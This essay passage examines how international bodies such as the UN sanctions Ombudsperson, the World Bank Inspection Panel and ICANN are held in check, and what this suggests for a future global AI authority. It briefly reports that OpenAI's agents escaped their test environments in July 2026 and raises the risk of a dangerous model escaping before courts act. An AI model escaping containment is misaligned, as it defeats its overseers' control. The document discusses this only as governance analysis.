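Governments cause part of the delay, because the office cannot compel them to hand over evidence. Richard Malanjum, a former chief justice of Malaysia who was then Ombudsperson, wrote in the United Nations' *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024) that some governments opposed a removal without saying why, and that those that had proposed a listing often provided very little to support it. He held that missing information should not automatically count against the person on the list.

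The office is also not fully independent. Malanjum was a consultant whose contract depended on the UN budget, and one UN department administered both the office and the committee it advised. He told the committee that nobody had ever tried to influence a recommendation (United Nations, 2023). But in one case he had to cancel interviews because there were no funds for travel, which lengthened the procedure by two months. In March 2025 he gave notice that he would leave that October.

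The Ombudsperson cannot stop a listing before it takes effect or award compensation for a mistaken one. The office covers only the al-Qaeda and Islamic State list, and requests about other lists go to a separate contact point with a weaker procedure. The Security Council also has to keep renewing the office's mandate, while the sanctions have no end date. The current mandate ends in June 2027, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 June 2024 from the Secretary-General* (2024).

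### Constitutional and authoritarian orders

*Which post-Westphalia?* (Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl, 2015) rates international bodies on how they acquire authority and what limits their use of it. The scale for acquiring authority runs from democratic, where the people subject to the rules have a say in them, to autocratic, where a body gives itself new powers. The scale for limits runs from judicialised, where anyone affected can go to an independent court, to arbitrary, where not even human rights restrict what the body does. The paper calls an order constitutional only if it does well on both scales.

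On this account, most organisations fall in the middle of the scale. Governments negotiate behind closed doors, and the organisation is supposed to obey international law, but no court can check whether it does. EU competition policy is near the constitutional end because a company can challenge a penalty in court. The World Bank's Inspection Panel scores lower because it can only make recommendations.

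Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl place the Security Council's counter-terrorism rules at the authoritarian end of their spectrum. The Council gave itself the power to make general laws when it passed Resolution 1373, and it froze people's money without legal review. Kreuder-Sonnen and Zangl don't think the Ombudsperson solves this problem, because people on the sanctions list still have to argue for their own removal and never get a hearing before an independent tribunal.

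Another of their cases is closer to AI regulation. In 2006 the Council ordered Iran to suspend all uranium enrichment, although the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantees a right to peaceful nuclear energy. They argue that the Council could enforce Iran's inspection duties but could not take away a treaty right indefinitely. Many lawyers would reply that the UN Charter lets the Council override other treaties. If those lawyers are right, a clause in an AI treaty that protected ordinary uses of computing power would not bind the Council.

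These scales measure procedure, not the quality of decisions. A Paper Leviathan could score well on both while achieving nothing, and an authoritarian body might prevent a disaster. The German jurist Carl Schmitt argued in the early 1930s that only an unconstrained executive could save the constitution in an emergency. Hans Kelsen replied that the executive was the power most likely to violate it. People would often make Schmitt's argument to an AI authority, because a dangerous model might escape before any court could meet.

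In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), Kreuder-Sonnen finds that such powers sometimes become permanent after a crisis, which he calls a ratchet, and that critics sometimes force them back. He argues that the result depends largely on whether the organisation can persuade others that its measures were necessary and proportionate. In 2003 the head of the World Health Organization, Gro Harlem Brundtland, issued travel warnings about SARS without legal authority. Two years later member states wrote a power to issue emergency recommendations into the organisation's rules. The UN Security Council partly retreated under pressure, adding safeguards to its terrorism list but keeping the list.

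It might be especially hard to tell whether an emergency order against an AI developer had been necessary. If the authority stopped a training run, nobody would know what the finished model could have done. Officials could claim that they had averted a catastrophe and ask for more power. Critics would have a better chance of answering them if the authority had to preserve the unfinished model and its records for independent experts, and if its emergency powers expired unless members voted to renew them.

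### Closing a data centre on secret evidence

Suppose a member government gives an AI authority secret intelligence about a forbidden training run in a Chilean data centre. The authority orders the whole building to close immediately, and Chile's regulator cuts the power. No existing treaty covers such a case.

The building's owner, the AI developer and a hospital that kept its records there would all want to appeal, though nobody has accused the hospital of anything. If the treaty followed the usual pattern and gave rights only to states, Chile alone could complain, and its government might stay silent to protect its supply of chips. Anyone who suffered direct harm would therefore need a right of appeal that did not depend on their government.

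A Chilean court could review the regulator's order, as the European judges reviewed the EU's regulation. But if the court annulled it, Chile would have to disobey either its own court or the treaty. Courts in different countries might also disagree, and developers could move to wherever judges were most lenient. A tribunal created by the treaty could give a single answer. It would need the fixed terms and secure budget that the Ombudsperson lacks, and a way to appoint judges that no single government could block.

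National courts would help even less if the authority could close the building directly, for instance by refusing to renew the permits that kept its chips running. There would then be no Chilean order to annul, and the authority's immunity would leave the hospital in the same position as the cholera victims. An authority that depends less on governments to carry out its decisions therefore has a greater need for its own tribunal.

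Such a tribunal would have to work much faster than the bodies that heard Kadi's case. After fourteen months the customers would have left and the chips would have lost much of their value. But a long hearing before closure could give the developer time to finish the model and copy it elsewhere. The compromise in the 2008 ruling suggests closing first and hearing the case soon afterwards. A judge might check within three days that the authority had some basis for its order, and the tribunal might hold a full hearing within a month. The order would lapse if the authority missed either deadline. The authority could also stop only the suspected training run and leave the hospital's records online.

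The secret evidence is a harder problem, because the government that supplied it may refuse to let the owner see it. In some British cases, a government law officer appoints a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret material and argues for the excluded party. This is better than nothing, but the advocate generally cannot discuss the material with that party after seeing it, and so may miss an innocent explanation for an accusation.

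An AI case has one advantage over a terrorism case, which is that inspectors can examine the machines once the building has closed. The authority would need secret intelligence to justify only the first few days, and after that it should be able to rely on chip records, stored models and interviews. If inspectors found nothing and the intelligence remained secret even from the judges, the tribunal could follow the 2013 ruling and treat the accusation as unproven. An owner might have deleted the records first, so the treaty would need to require owners to keep them and let judges draw conclusions if they are missing.

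Someone should also have to pay for a wrongful closure. Otherwise a government could use false intelligence to shut down a rival country's company for a month at no risk. The tribunal could compensate the company from the authority's budget and recover the money from any government that knowingly misled the inspectors.

### Who defends the judges

Acemoglu and Robinson would probably doubt that a tribunal could keep a global AI authority in check by itself, since they argue that a constitution is worth little unless an organised society is ready to defend it. On this view, the constraint that courts impose comes from that society.

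Parts of the Kadi story support them. Three Swedish citizens of Somali origin were put on the sanctions list in November 2001. Supporters in Sweden raised money for them, and the Swedish government took up their case. The sanctions committee removed two of them in August 2002, six years before the European court's first ruling. Governments also campaigned together for fairer procedures at the UN. And the European court had power over the Council and the Commission only because governments and national courts across the EU were used to obeying it.

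But no mass movement backed Kadi, an alleged supporter of al-Qaeda. The EU institutions and the British government fought his case, then complied with rulings they disliked. Society's support for the courts in general allowed them to protect a man whom few people would have defended. The cholera victims had far more public sympathy but no court that would hear them, and they got an apology and very little money. The cases differ in other ways, including Kadi's ability to pay for years of litigation, so they suggest, but don't prove, that judges do more than pass on pressure from society.

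A tribunal that only restrains an AI authority would need less force behind it than a court that commands a state. The authority would rely on governments to enforce its orders, and a ruling against it would give them a lawful reason not to. But the tribunal would struggle to make the authority inspect a powerful member that the authority had chosen not to inspect, because someone would then have to get inspectors into that member's territory.

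Review also depends on someone bringing cases. Lawyers assisted in 64 of the Ombudsperson's 112 cases. Malanjum believed the office received few requests from some regions because listed people, and even their governments, did not know it existed.

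## Transnational civil society as the constraining side

A right to complain is of little use unless someone tells people about it, helps them write the complaint and applies pressure if nobody answers. Across borders, this work falls mostly to transnational civil society, meaning the campaigns, professional networks, unions, scientists and advocacy groups that organise outside government. These groups are closer to what Acemoglu and Robinson mean by society than governments or judges are, because they consist of people who have chosen to act together.

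Transnational civil society groups can do much of what an organised society does within a country. They can expose what a global AI authority would rather hide and shame it in the press, and the scientists among them can test its technical claims. They can also lobby a parliament to withhold funding, or sue the governments that carry out the authority's orders.

Transnational campaigners lack the usual means of pressuring a ruler. The public doesn't elect the head of an international agency, so campaigners cannot threaten to vote the head out. They cannot withhold taxes from the agency, because governments fund it. A strike would hurt an employer or a national economy long before it hurt the agency. The people under a global authority also don't form a single public. A scandal that fills the newspapers in Brazil may pass unnoticed in Japan, and no shared election makes politicians in both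 countries talk about it.

It isn't even obvious where to protest. The group Pause IA planned to march through Paris from the American embassy to the Chinese one on 14 November 2026 to demand an international treaty to stop the AI race (Boero, 2026, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*). No AI authority existed for the protesters to march on, but the same route might make sense even if one did, since the authority could do little without the consent of those two governments.

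### The boomerang

The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink explained how such groups can still win. Their 1998 book *Activists Beyond Borders* describes a "boomerang" pattern, which begins when a government ignores or represses local activists. According to the summary in E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar*, the activists ask international non-governmental organisations for help, and those organisations rally foreign governments or international institutions to put pressure on whoever is blocking the activists at home.

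One of Keck and Sikkink's cases is Argentina, where the military government that took power in 1976 abducted and killed thousands of people. Their relatives got no answers from the courts, so they and local human rights groups sent testimony abroad. Amnesty International publicised it, and the United States cut off military aid. In 1978 the generals agreed to a visit by the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in return for American export finance. Disappearances fell at about this time, but that could also be because the army had by then crushed the armed groups it was fighting.

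Campaigners can win attention with reliable information and a vivid story, but attention alone seldom changes what a government does. They also need leverage, which usually means an ally who can withhold something the government wants. It helps if the government has made written promises, because campaigners can then compare its conduct with what it promised.

The boomerang therefore depends on the power of others, just as an AI authority would. This could make it hard to use against the authority, because the governments that campaigners would ask for help might be the same ones that wanted the harmful order. In the original model, the international institution is also an ally against a government, whereas campaigners against an AI authority would need governments as allies against an international institution. There is a precedent in India, where villagers and their foreign allies challenged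 the World Bank.

### The Narmada dam and the World Bank

In 1985 the World Bank agreed to lend India $450 million for the Sardar Sarovar dam, on the Narmada river, and its canals. The Indian government expected the dam to irrigate 1.8 million hectares and bring drinking water to dry areas. According to the University of Kassel's *Origin and Tasks*, opponents said the wider Narmada scheme would displace 300,000 people, most of them indigenous, without adequate compensation. A grassroots movement, the Narmada Bachao Andolan (Save the Narmada Movement), organised resistance in the valley.

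Medha Patkar, who led the campaign against India's Sardar Sarovar dam, testified before a subcommittee of the US Congress in 1989, with help from environmental groups in Washington. Campaigners in Japan persuaded their government to withdraw its loan for the dam's turbines. In 1991 the World Bank, which was also funding the project, commissioned the first independent review in its history, under Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme. Morse reported in June 1992 that the Bank had broken its own rules on resettlement and the environment, and advised it to step back from the project.

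The Bank's directors voted that October to continue, on condition that India met a set of targets within six months. By then the opponents had taken out full-page advertisements in the *Financial Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*. *Wanted*, a commentary in the Indian magazine Down To Earth, had already called on the Bank to withdraw completely, and its full title asked for an independent appeals institution. In March 1993 India gave up the rest of the loan, after the Bank had paid out $280 million.

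Six months later, on 22 September 1993, the Bank's directors set up an appeals institution, the Inspection Panel. An internal review had criticised the Bank's "approval culture", in which staff gained more from getting loans approved than from making projects work. Barney Frank, who chaired the subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that dealt with the Bank, had made clear that American money for the Bank's poorest borrowers depended on a complaints body. Eveline Herfkens, then the Dutch director, said that after Narmada "there was no way to avoid the Inspection Panel" (Inspection Panel, 2018).

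So the villagers' protest reached the Bank partly through Congress, which controlled some of the Bank's money. A year later, Congress used its control over funding again to get an inspector for the UN. But Congress would have had much less reason to act on the Bank without Patkar's movement, and campaigners had worked out what to ask for before the politicians took it up.

### What the Panel can do

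Anyone who believes that a World Bank project has harmed them, or is likely to, can take part in a complaint to the Bank's Inspection Panel without asking their government. The Panel's three members each serve a single five-year term. They investigate whether the Bank followed its own policies and report to its directors, not to the managers who run the projects. They cannot stop a project or award compensation.

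The Panel received more than 120 complaints in its first 25 years and carried out fewer than forty full investigations. In the early years, directors from borrowing countries blocked several investigations it recommended because they saw them as attacks on their governments. In 1999, the directors agreed to let an investigation go ahead if the complaint met the formal requirements.

Some complaints led the Bank to withdraw its support. The first, in 1994, concerned Arun III, a large dam in Nepal, and the Bank dropped the project the following year. In Uganda, villagers complained that workers on a Bank-funded road had sexually abused local girls, and the Bank cancelled its funding in 2015.

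A case from Cambodia shows how the Panel can work as part of a boomerang. In 2009, families around Boeung Kak lake in Phnom Penh complained that a Bank land registration project had denied them titles, which left them open to eviction by a developer. The Panel found that the Bank had broken its own rules. The Cambodian government refused to cooperate, so the Bank stopped making new loans to the country and announced this in August 2011. Within days the prime minister granted land to more than 700 families. More than 3,000 other families had already left and got nothing.

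People disagree about the Panel's record. Albie Sachs, a former judge of South Africa's Constitutional Court, said that it had "changed the very culture and methodology of the World Bank", according to Devex's *25 years of accountability at the World Bank*. He argued that the greatest benefit came from better projects that never led to a complaint. That is plausible but hard to verify, and he was speaking at the Panel's anniversary. The Centre for Financial Accountability, an Indian group that credits the Narmada movement with the Panel's creation, calls the Panel a well-meant effort that was left unfinished. By 2018 there were 17 similar bodies at other institutions, so later campaigners had precedents to build on.

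India built the dam anyway, paying for it without the Bank. Its Supreme Court allowed construction to resume in 2000 after a long halt, and Narendra Modi inaugurated the finished dam in 2017. The campaign had restrained the Bank but not the Indian government, and once the Bank had left, the villagers could no longer use its rules against the project. An AI authority's complaints body would have the same weakness. If a member state left and carried on alone, people harmed by its AI projects could no longer turn to that body when they most needed it.

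### ICANN and the Empowered Community

Civil society has a seat inside the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which it did not have at the World Bank. ICANN coordinates the internet's system of domain names, and it decides who may run each domain ending, such as .org, and on what terms. It was founded in California in 1998 as a non-profit corporation, without a treaty, and its decisions affect internet users in almost every country.

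Until 2016 ICANN did its central work under a contract with the US Department of Commerce, which could in principle have given the job to someone else. The department announced in 2014 that it would hand over its oversight role, but not to another government or an intergovernmental body. Four American states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge refused to block it, and the contract lapsed on 1 October 2016.

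ICANN's participants designed the Empowered Community, which has five members, to replace the government's oversight. One member represents the bodies that allocate internet addresses, and another represents the managers of national domain endings such as .fr. A third brings together the businesses and non-commercial users concerned with general endings. The other two are committees, one for ordinary users and one for governments.

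Together, the members can reject ICANN's budget or strategic plan, block changes to its bylaws, and remove individual directors or the whole board. Rejecting a budget or recalling the board requires the support of four members, with no more than one against. Governments therefore have a say but cannot veto decisions, which is a more radical arrangement than any at the UN.

The Empowered Community appears never to have rejected a budget or recalled the board. The threat of doing so may be enough to keep directors careful. Its four groups may also be so different that they rarely agree, which was the problem with a divided constraining side in the formal model.

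### Who stopped the .org sale

Charities and campaign groups all over the world use domain names ending in .org. Public Interest Registry, a non-profit, runs .org under contract with ICANN. In 2019 it belonged to another non-profit, the Internet Society. In June that year, ICANN renewed the contract and removed the limit on what the registry could charge. ICANN had received over 3,000 comments against this and only six from individuals in favour, according to an official letter quoted by IP Twins (2020).

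That November the Internet Society announced that it was selling the registry to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm. The price was $1.13 billion (Murphy, *As ICANN meets to decide .org's fate*, 2020). Non-profits feared that the new owner would raise prices or cut off groups that governments disliked. They collected signatures and protested outside ICANN's headquarters in Los Angeles. Marc Rotenberg, a former chair of the registry who led a privacy group at the time, called the secrecy of the deal "a failure of process" (EPIC, *ICANN Delays .ORG Sale After California Attorney General Objects*, 2020).

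The sale needed ICANN's consent. The Empowered Community had no specific power to block it, since its powers covered ICANN's own budget, rules and directors rather than the ownership of a contractor. It could have threatened to remove the board but did not.

California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, regulated ICANN because his office supervises charitable organisations in the state, as ICANN (2020) acknowledged in January. On 15 April, a day before the board was due to discuss the sale, Becerra wrote to ICANN urging it to reject the deal. The board postponed its decision to 4 May, and Gizmodo relayed a report that the letter had unnerved ICANN. Domain Name Wire wrote that Becerra, unlike the other opponents, "has teeth", because he could take action beyond this one deal if ICANN ignored him.

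The board refused its consent on 30 April. It objected to replacing a non-profit with a company that would answer to investors, and to the deal's $360 million of debt. Campaigners had made similar arguments for months, and Becerra's letter drew on advice from ICANN's own committee for ordinary users. The board might have refused without the letter, but the timing suggests that it mattered. The most likely explanation is that the board acted under threat from California, using arguments that civil society had supplied.

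### A global regulator under Californian law

ICANN is some evidence that a worldwide regulator can be constrained without a world state. It has real power over a global resource, and that resource's users have formal means of removing its leaders. It also gave up a deal that many of those users opposed, without the involvement of a global parliament or police force.

Yet nearly all of this depends on a national legal system. The designers of the Empowered Community made it a legal entity under Californian law so that this global body could enforce its powers in Californian courts, as a party to a contract would. Without those courts, it could remove directors only if they were willing to go.

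This arrangement disadvantages everyone outside California. Becerra answered to Californian voters, and a charity in Kenya could not hold him accountable. In 2020 the voters' interests happened to coincide with the charity's, but a later attorney general might press ICANN to do something that Californians liked and Kenyans did not. ICANN must also obey American sanctions law, so it may need a licence from the US government before it can deal with certain countries.

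The founders of an AI authority could register it as a non-profit in one country or create it by treaty and give it immunity. That country's courts could enforce a non-profit's rules, but China would be unlikely to admit inspectors whose employer answered to an American state official. Immunity would stop any attorney general from interfering, but it would also leave nobody able to enforce the powers of an Empowered Community. A treaty could try to combine the advantages by letting named groups outside government reject a budget or dismiss a director, with an international tribunal to enforce those powers, but governments have not accepted anything like this in a security matter.

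Deciding which groups get seats would also be difficult. Many of ICANN's active participants earn their living from domain names, so they have a reason to follow dull meetings for years. In an AI authority, the equivalent participants would be the AI companies. If they took most of the non-government seats, the body meant to represent society would mainly represent the firms being inspected.

After OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July 2026, 15 US state attorneys general demanded that the company preserve the evidence (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Campaigners could have made the same demand, but the attorneys general could go to court if OpenAI refused.

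### The call for red lines

The largest effort so far by people outside government to get an international AI agreement is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. Its organisers launched it in September 2025 as the UN General Assembly met. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The red lines would be things that AI systems must never do or be used for. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, a non-profit, manage the campaign.

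More than 200 people signed at the start, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. The campaign has since counted more than 90 organisations and over 300 prominent individuals, including Acemoglu and Ahmet Üzümcü, who ran the chemical weapons watchdog after Bustani's time. Senior staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but the companies' chief executives did not. Several leading Chinese scientists and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also signed.

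The call doesn't commit its signatories to any particular red line. The organisers give examples, such as banning AI systems that copy themselves without human authorisation and keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, but leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Leaving the definitions open probably helped attract so many signatories, but it also postponed the hardest disagreements, because governments that support red lines in general may object to every specific one.

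In the six months after the launch, the organisers held six workshops in five countries and dealt with diplomats from more than twenty. They said their deadline could be met if the General Assembly passed a resolution inviting negotiations, or if a group of willing states launched talks on a binding treaty.

By early December 2026 neither had happened. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Paris Call contains no shared limits on risk and that CeSIA said it lacked teeth. Even if governments met the deadline that Guterres proposed later that month, they would miss the campaign's deadline by almost eleven months. Transformer had predicted at the launch that American opposition would make concrete results unlikely.

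The campaign may still have changed what officials ask for. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, urged the countries that develop AI to agree on red lines. The agreed thresholds in that month's statement by 21 governments are a similar idea. But the escape of OpenAI's agents two months earlier had also given officials reason to worry, so it is hard to tell how much the campaign contributed.

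The organisers point to the 1997 treaty banning landmines as proof that campaigners and medium-sized countries can make binding rules without the largest military powers. That treaty did a lot of good, partly because each country that joined could stop laying mines without waiting for the others. But a ban on dangerous AI that left out the United States and China would not cover most of the companies able to build it. Since 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have also decided to leave the landmine treaty because they fear Russia.

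### A place in the room

Civil society also has a formal place in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Campaigners and academics took part in its first meeting along with governments and companies. They could speak and submit proposals but, unlike ICANN's participants, they could not reject a budget or remove anyone.

Civil society groups that are heard can influence what international bodies do. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group, sent the UN's advisory body on AI a five-point plan that included an international panel to monitor AI's effects on society. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, say that the plan influenced the body's recommendations, which helped bring about the UN's scientific panel. They work for the group that wrote the plan, and many others had proposed a scientific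 panel for AI, so it is uncertain how much influence the plan had.

All this is influence over whether to build an authority, which is different from restraining one that exists. The Narmada movement organised against an institution that was already harming the movement's members, whereas most of the groups behind the red lines want governments to create a stronger institution than any they have now. The organisers say a treaty should rest on a list of prohibitions, verification methods and an independent oversight body, but they do not include a right of appeal for people whom that body harms.

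Campaigners who have spent years asking for an authority may be slow to criticise it, particularly if its opponents would use the criticism to destroy it. Some would take jobs there, and others would depend on it for information. They could do all this in good faith. Other groups would probably have to restrain the authority, such as digital rights organisations, universities that had lost access to chips, or developers of open models. These groups would have the motive but might lack the experience, unless governments gave them a role when writing the treaty.

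The existing groups also do not all agree. Yoshua Bengio's safety organisation, LawZero, supported the Paris Call that CeSIA criticised. According to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*, more than 60 organisations and experts have asked for a complete moratorium on frontier AI, which goes well beyond a list of red lines. Such differences are healthy in public debate, but an authority could exploit them by consulting only the groups it found easiest to deal with.

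### Whom the campaigners speak for

These campaigners are unelected. The red lines campaign accepts signatures only from individuals and organisations "of significant standing or achievement", and its team reviews each one. This is a sensible way to persuade diplomats, but it does not show that the campaign has popular support. The classic boomerang has some protection against this weakness because it starts with local people who ask for help. *Inverting the Boomerang* (2016) describes some campaigns that international groups start themselves before looking for local partners. Much AI campaigning seems closer to this second pattern.

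The same people also appear in several of these efforts. Rotenberg, who opposed the .org sale, later founded the Center for AI and Digital Policy, signed the call for red lines and co-wrote the essay on the UN. An optimist would see this as society building capacity, since someone who has learned to fight one global regulator can use that experience against another. It also suggests that few people do such work.

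Broader groups have started to join. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI, has the support of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several religious organisations. Teachers and actors can vote their union leaders out, so the unions' endorsements are stronger evidence of what ordinary people want. Most endorsers are American, however, so the declaration shows little about what people in Indonesia or Nigeria think.

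Campaigners can also reply that they do not need to be representative because they do not make the decisions. A group that exposes an abuse is useful if its facts are right, whoever its members are. This defends investigators and whistleblowers well. It works less well for a group that wants a vote on an authority's budget, because a vote is a share of power and others can reasonably ask who gave it to the group.

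Funding raises a similar problem. The largest charitable funder of work on AI safety, Coefficient Giving (known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy), gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. Groups that hope for another grant can guess which subjects to avoid, so a funder can influence them without giving orders. Unions are safer because their members pay for them. The IAEA also depends on a few sources of money, but a constraining side that depends on one couple's fortune could disappear if they changed their minds.

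Civil society is weakest in countries where the government forbids people to organise. Independent groups could hold a march between two embassies in Paris but not in Beijing. The Chinese signatories of the call for red lines are mainly scientists and institutes that need the state's approval. They may be sincere, but they could not easily campaign against an AI authority that their government supported. The boomerang strategy is meant for people in this position, but it requires someone inside the country to get information out and a foreign ally with leverage, and few foreign governments have much leverage over China.

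Scientists have sometimes worked together across the border between rival countries. In 1986 an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near the main Soviet nuclear test site. American researchers were working there within weeks, while the two governments were still arguing about whether anyone could verify a test ban. The researchers had no official authority, yet they helped show that inspection was possible. But they needed Mikhail Gorbachev's permission, and he had his own reasons for giving it. AI scientists could perhaps do something similar by testing methods for monitoring chips in two rival countries, if both governments allowed it.

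Even in a free country, campaigners would struggle to get the information they need. The Narmada villagers knew that the water would flood their fields, but few people outside an AI company can tell whether a model is dangerous or whether an inspector has treated the company unfairly. Under the Paris Call, developers promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate". The text published by the Government of the Netherlands also commits policymakers to offer confidential channels through which whistleblowers, including company employees, can raise concerns about systemic risks without fear of retaliation.

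Employees could be among the most useful members of the constraining side. Over a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter in early 2026 urging their employers to keep limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to the red lines campaign. Employees also know things that campaigners can't learn from outside. But the promised reporting channels lead to governments, so an employee who reported abuse by an AI authority might be reporting it to a government that ordered it. A treaty could instead let employees and the authority's own inspectors take such evidence directly to the tribunal.

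## Do international authority and its constraints grow together?

Few people have a reason to learn how to control an AI authority before one exists. The tribunals, campaigns and reporting channels that might restrain it are weak or hypothetical today, but that would matter less if creating the authority led people to build them. The growth of the state seems to have had this effect in Britain. Acemoglu and Robinson cite Charles Tilly's finding that British protest in the mid-eighteenth century was mostly about local people and local issues. By 1833 people were forming associations to press demands on a national scale. Tilly attributed this change to the growth of the state's revenue, spending and staff.

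Authority and its constraints would grow together above the state only if two claims were true. A stronger international organisation would have to lead the people it affects to gain more control over it, and their control would have to make the organisation more capable. Acemoglu and Robinson propose no test of this for international bodies, so any criteria are an extension of their theory. Good evidence for the first claim would be a lasting means of control, such as a right of appeal or a power to dismiss officials, that people gained because the organisation had become more powerful. Protest that produced no lasting control would not be enough. Evidence for the second claim would have to show that the organisation then got more compliance, money or tasks than it could have expected without the new control. It would count against the theory if organisations usually gained power without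 anyone gaining control over them, or if control mostly left them weaker.

International authority and its constraints could have grown together without either causing the other, so a correlation alone would prove little. After the Cold War, governments gave many international bodies more power, and it also became easier for campaigners to organise across borders.

### When authority becomes controversial

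The political scientist Michael Zürn (2020), in *On the role of contestations, the power of reflexive authority*, explains how international authority provokes opposition. He dates the present system to the 1990s, when international bodies began to intervene much more in countries' affairs, for instance by enforcing peace and pressing for open markets. Governments had usually defended such bodies on technical grounds, as experts solving shared problems. This was adequate while every government could refuse a decision. Once an organisation can bind societies that did not agree, people begin to ask whether its decisions are fair and who had a say in them. Zürn calls this public conflict politicisation.

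What happens next depends largely on the organisation's senior staff and the governments of powerful states. If they respond with real reforms, the organisation may keep its authority or gain more. If they offer only gestures, deadlock is likely, and governments may start to take power back. Pegram (2019), in a review of Zürn's *A Theory of Global Governance*, finds the evidence for this persuasive but objects that Zürn counts a reform as substantial once an organisation has formally adopted it, whether or not anyone carries it out. By that standard, the World Bank's Inspection Panel counted as a substantial reform in 1993, even though the Bank's directors did not agree to stop blocking its investigations until 1999.

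Only some opponents of an international organisation behave as society does in the narrow corridor. Zürn distinguishes reformists, who object to how an organisation uses its authority, from revisionists, who object to its having any. Reformists might end up shackling an AI authority, but revisionists would prefer to abolish it. Zürn thinks the balance between them depends on who has the resources to mobilise people, not on who has the better reasons. He has also conceded that a choice between decline and deepening is too simple. Dissatisfied governments often stay in an organisation while building a rival to it. China, for example, remained a member of the World Bank while leading the creation of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in 2016.

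Rauh and Zürn (2019), in *Authority, politicization, and alternative justifications*, checked part of this account against 128,853 articles about the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, the World Trade Organization and the North American Free Trade Agreement, published between 1992 and 2012 in international newspapers with an elite readership. They compared each institution's authority with the number of protests against it, the presence of civil society groups in the coverage, and arguments about fairness and participation. The overall pattern fitted the theory. More authority went with more protest, and protest gave civil society groups more of a voice. But the arguments about fairness and participation did not last, and the discussion tended to return to technical justifications.

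This is only weak support for a Red Queen effect, since the critics were heard but did not clearly gain any lasting capacity. Four institutions are also too few to settle the matter, and Rauh and Zürn present their analysis as a plausibility check on the theory. But newspaper coverage is a poor measure of lasting change. The Inspection Panel dates from the same period and was still taking complaints long after reporters had lost interest in the Narmada dam.

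### More access, but for whom?

In *Explaining the transnational design of international organizations* (2014), Jonas Tallberg, Thomas Sommerer, Theresa Squatrito and Christer Jönsson recorded the formal access that outsiders had to 298 bodies within 50 international organisations from 1950 to 2010. They found that access had expanded substantially in every region and policy area, and at every stage of the organisations' work. Many organisations also gained authority over the same decades, so at first sight authority and its constraints seem to have grown together, as the theory predicts.

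According to Tallberg and colleagues, organisations opened up mainly where they needed something outsiders could provide, where more of their members were democracies, and where governments worried less about sovereignty. This is less encouraging than the opening itself, because none of these conditions involves an organised society forcing organisations to open. Tallberg and colleagues also conclude that earlier researchers overestimated the influence of a new norm of participation because of the organisations they chose to study. Access also doesn't give outsiders control, as civil society's place in the UN's Global Dialogue shows.

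An AI authority would do badly on at least two of the three conditions. Its most important members would include autocracies, and its work would touch on military secrets. It would certainly need outside expertise, but the outsiders in the study include multinational corporations, so giving outsiders access might mainly benefit the AI companies the authority regulated.

The second claim, that opposition makes an organisation more capable, has had fewer direct tests. Sommerer and three other researchers later wrote a book about legitimacy crises, which they identified from peaks in public criticism of 32 organisations between 1985 and 2020. According to Global Policy's *Book Review*, they checked how each organisation's resources, formal powers and output of decisions changed afterwards. Usually there was no measurable change, and when there was, gains were as likely as losses. Organisations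 were more likely to gain powers and make more decisions in the long term if they had broad mandates, gave outsiders more access and faced several kinds of critics at once. But facing several kinds of critics also made budget cuts more likely.

These results count against the common assumption that opposition weakens international bodies, but they don't show that opposition generally strengthens them. The researchers relied on English-language news, so they may have missed criticism in much of the world. They also measured only complaints, not how tightly the organisations were controlled. An organisation could grow after a crisis because it had accepted new checks, or because its members had decided to ignore the critics.

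Hooghe and colleagues give constraints only a small role in explaining how authority grows. Open-ended contracts and shared norms explain more than half of the variation over time in the range of tasks that organisations take on, and more tasks lead to more delegation. An AI authority with one narrow job would therefore face less pressure to grow than the EU or the African Union.

In their theory, domestic opposition mostly slows the growth of international authority. When politicians persuade voters that an international body threatens the nation, governments become reluctant to give it more power, even if it needs that power to do its work. In *Contested World Order*, the same three researchers distinguish the radical left, which criticises international governance for its limits, from nationalists, who reject it in principle. Lenz (2017) warned that such a backlash could cause stagnation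 or even a loss of authority. This kind of opposition can stop an organisation from growing and still give no one more control over the powers it already has.

### Leaving as a bargaining tactic

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, found that the strongest organisations do not lose the most members. This suggests that growing authority does not simply drive states away. They counted 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year, with no recent increase. About half of the countries that left later came back. Countries were most likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from the other members' or when they were losing power relative to other states. However, governments may give strong powers mainly to organisations they already value, which would hide some of the effect of authority on withdrawal.

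In January 2026, President Trump announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies. According to Good Authority's *Good to know exiting an international organization*, only six of them are formal organisations with a treaty, a secretariat and at least three member states. Six would still be a record, since the United States had never left more than two in a year. But the list omits the most powerful bodies, such as the World Bank and NATO, where the American government has great influence.

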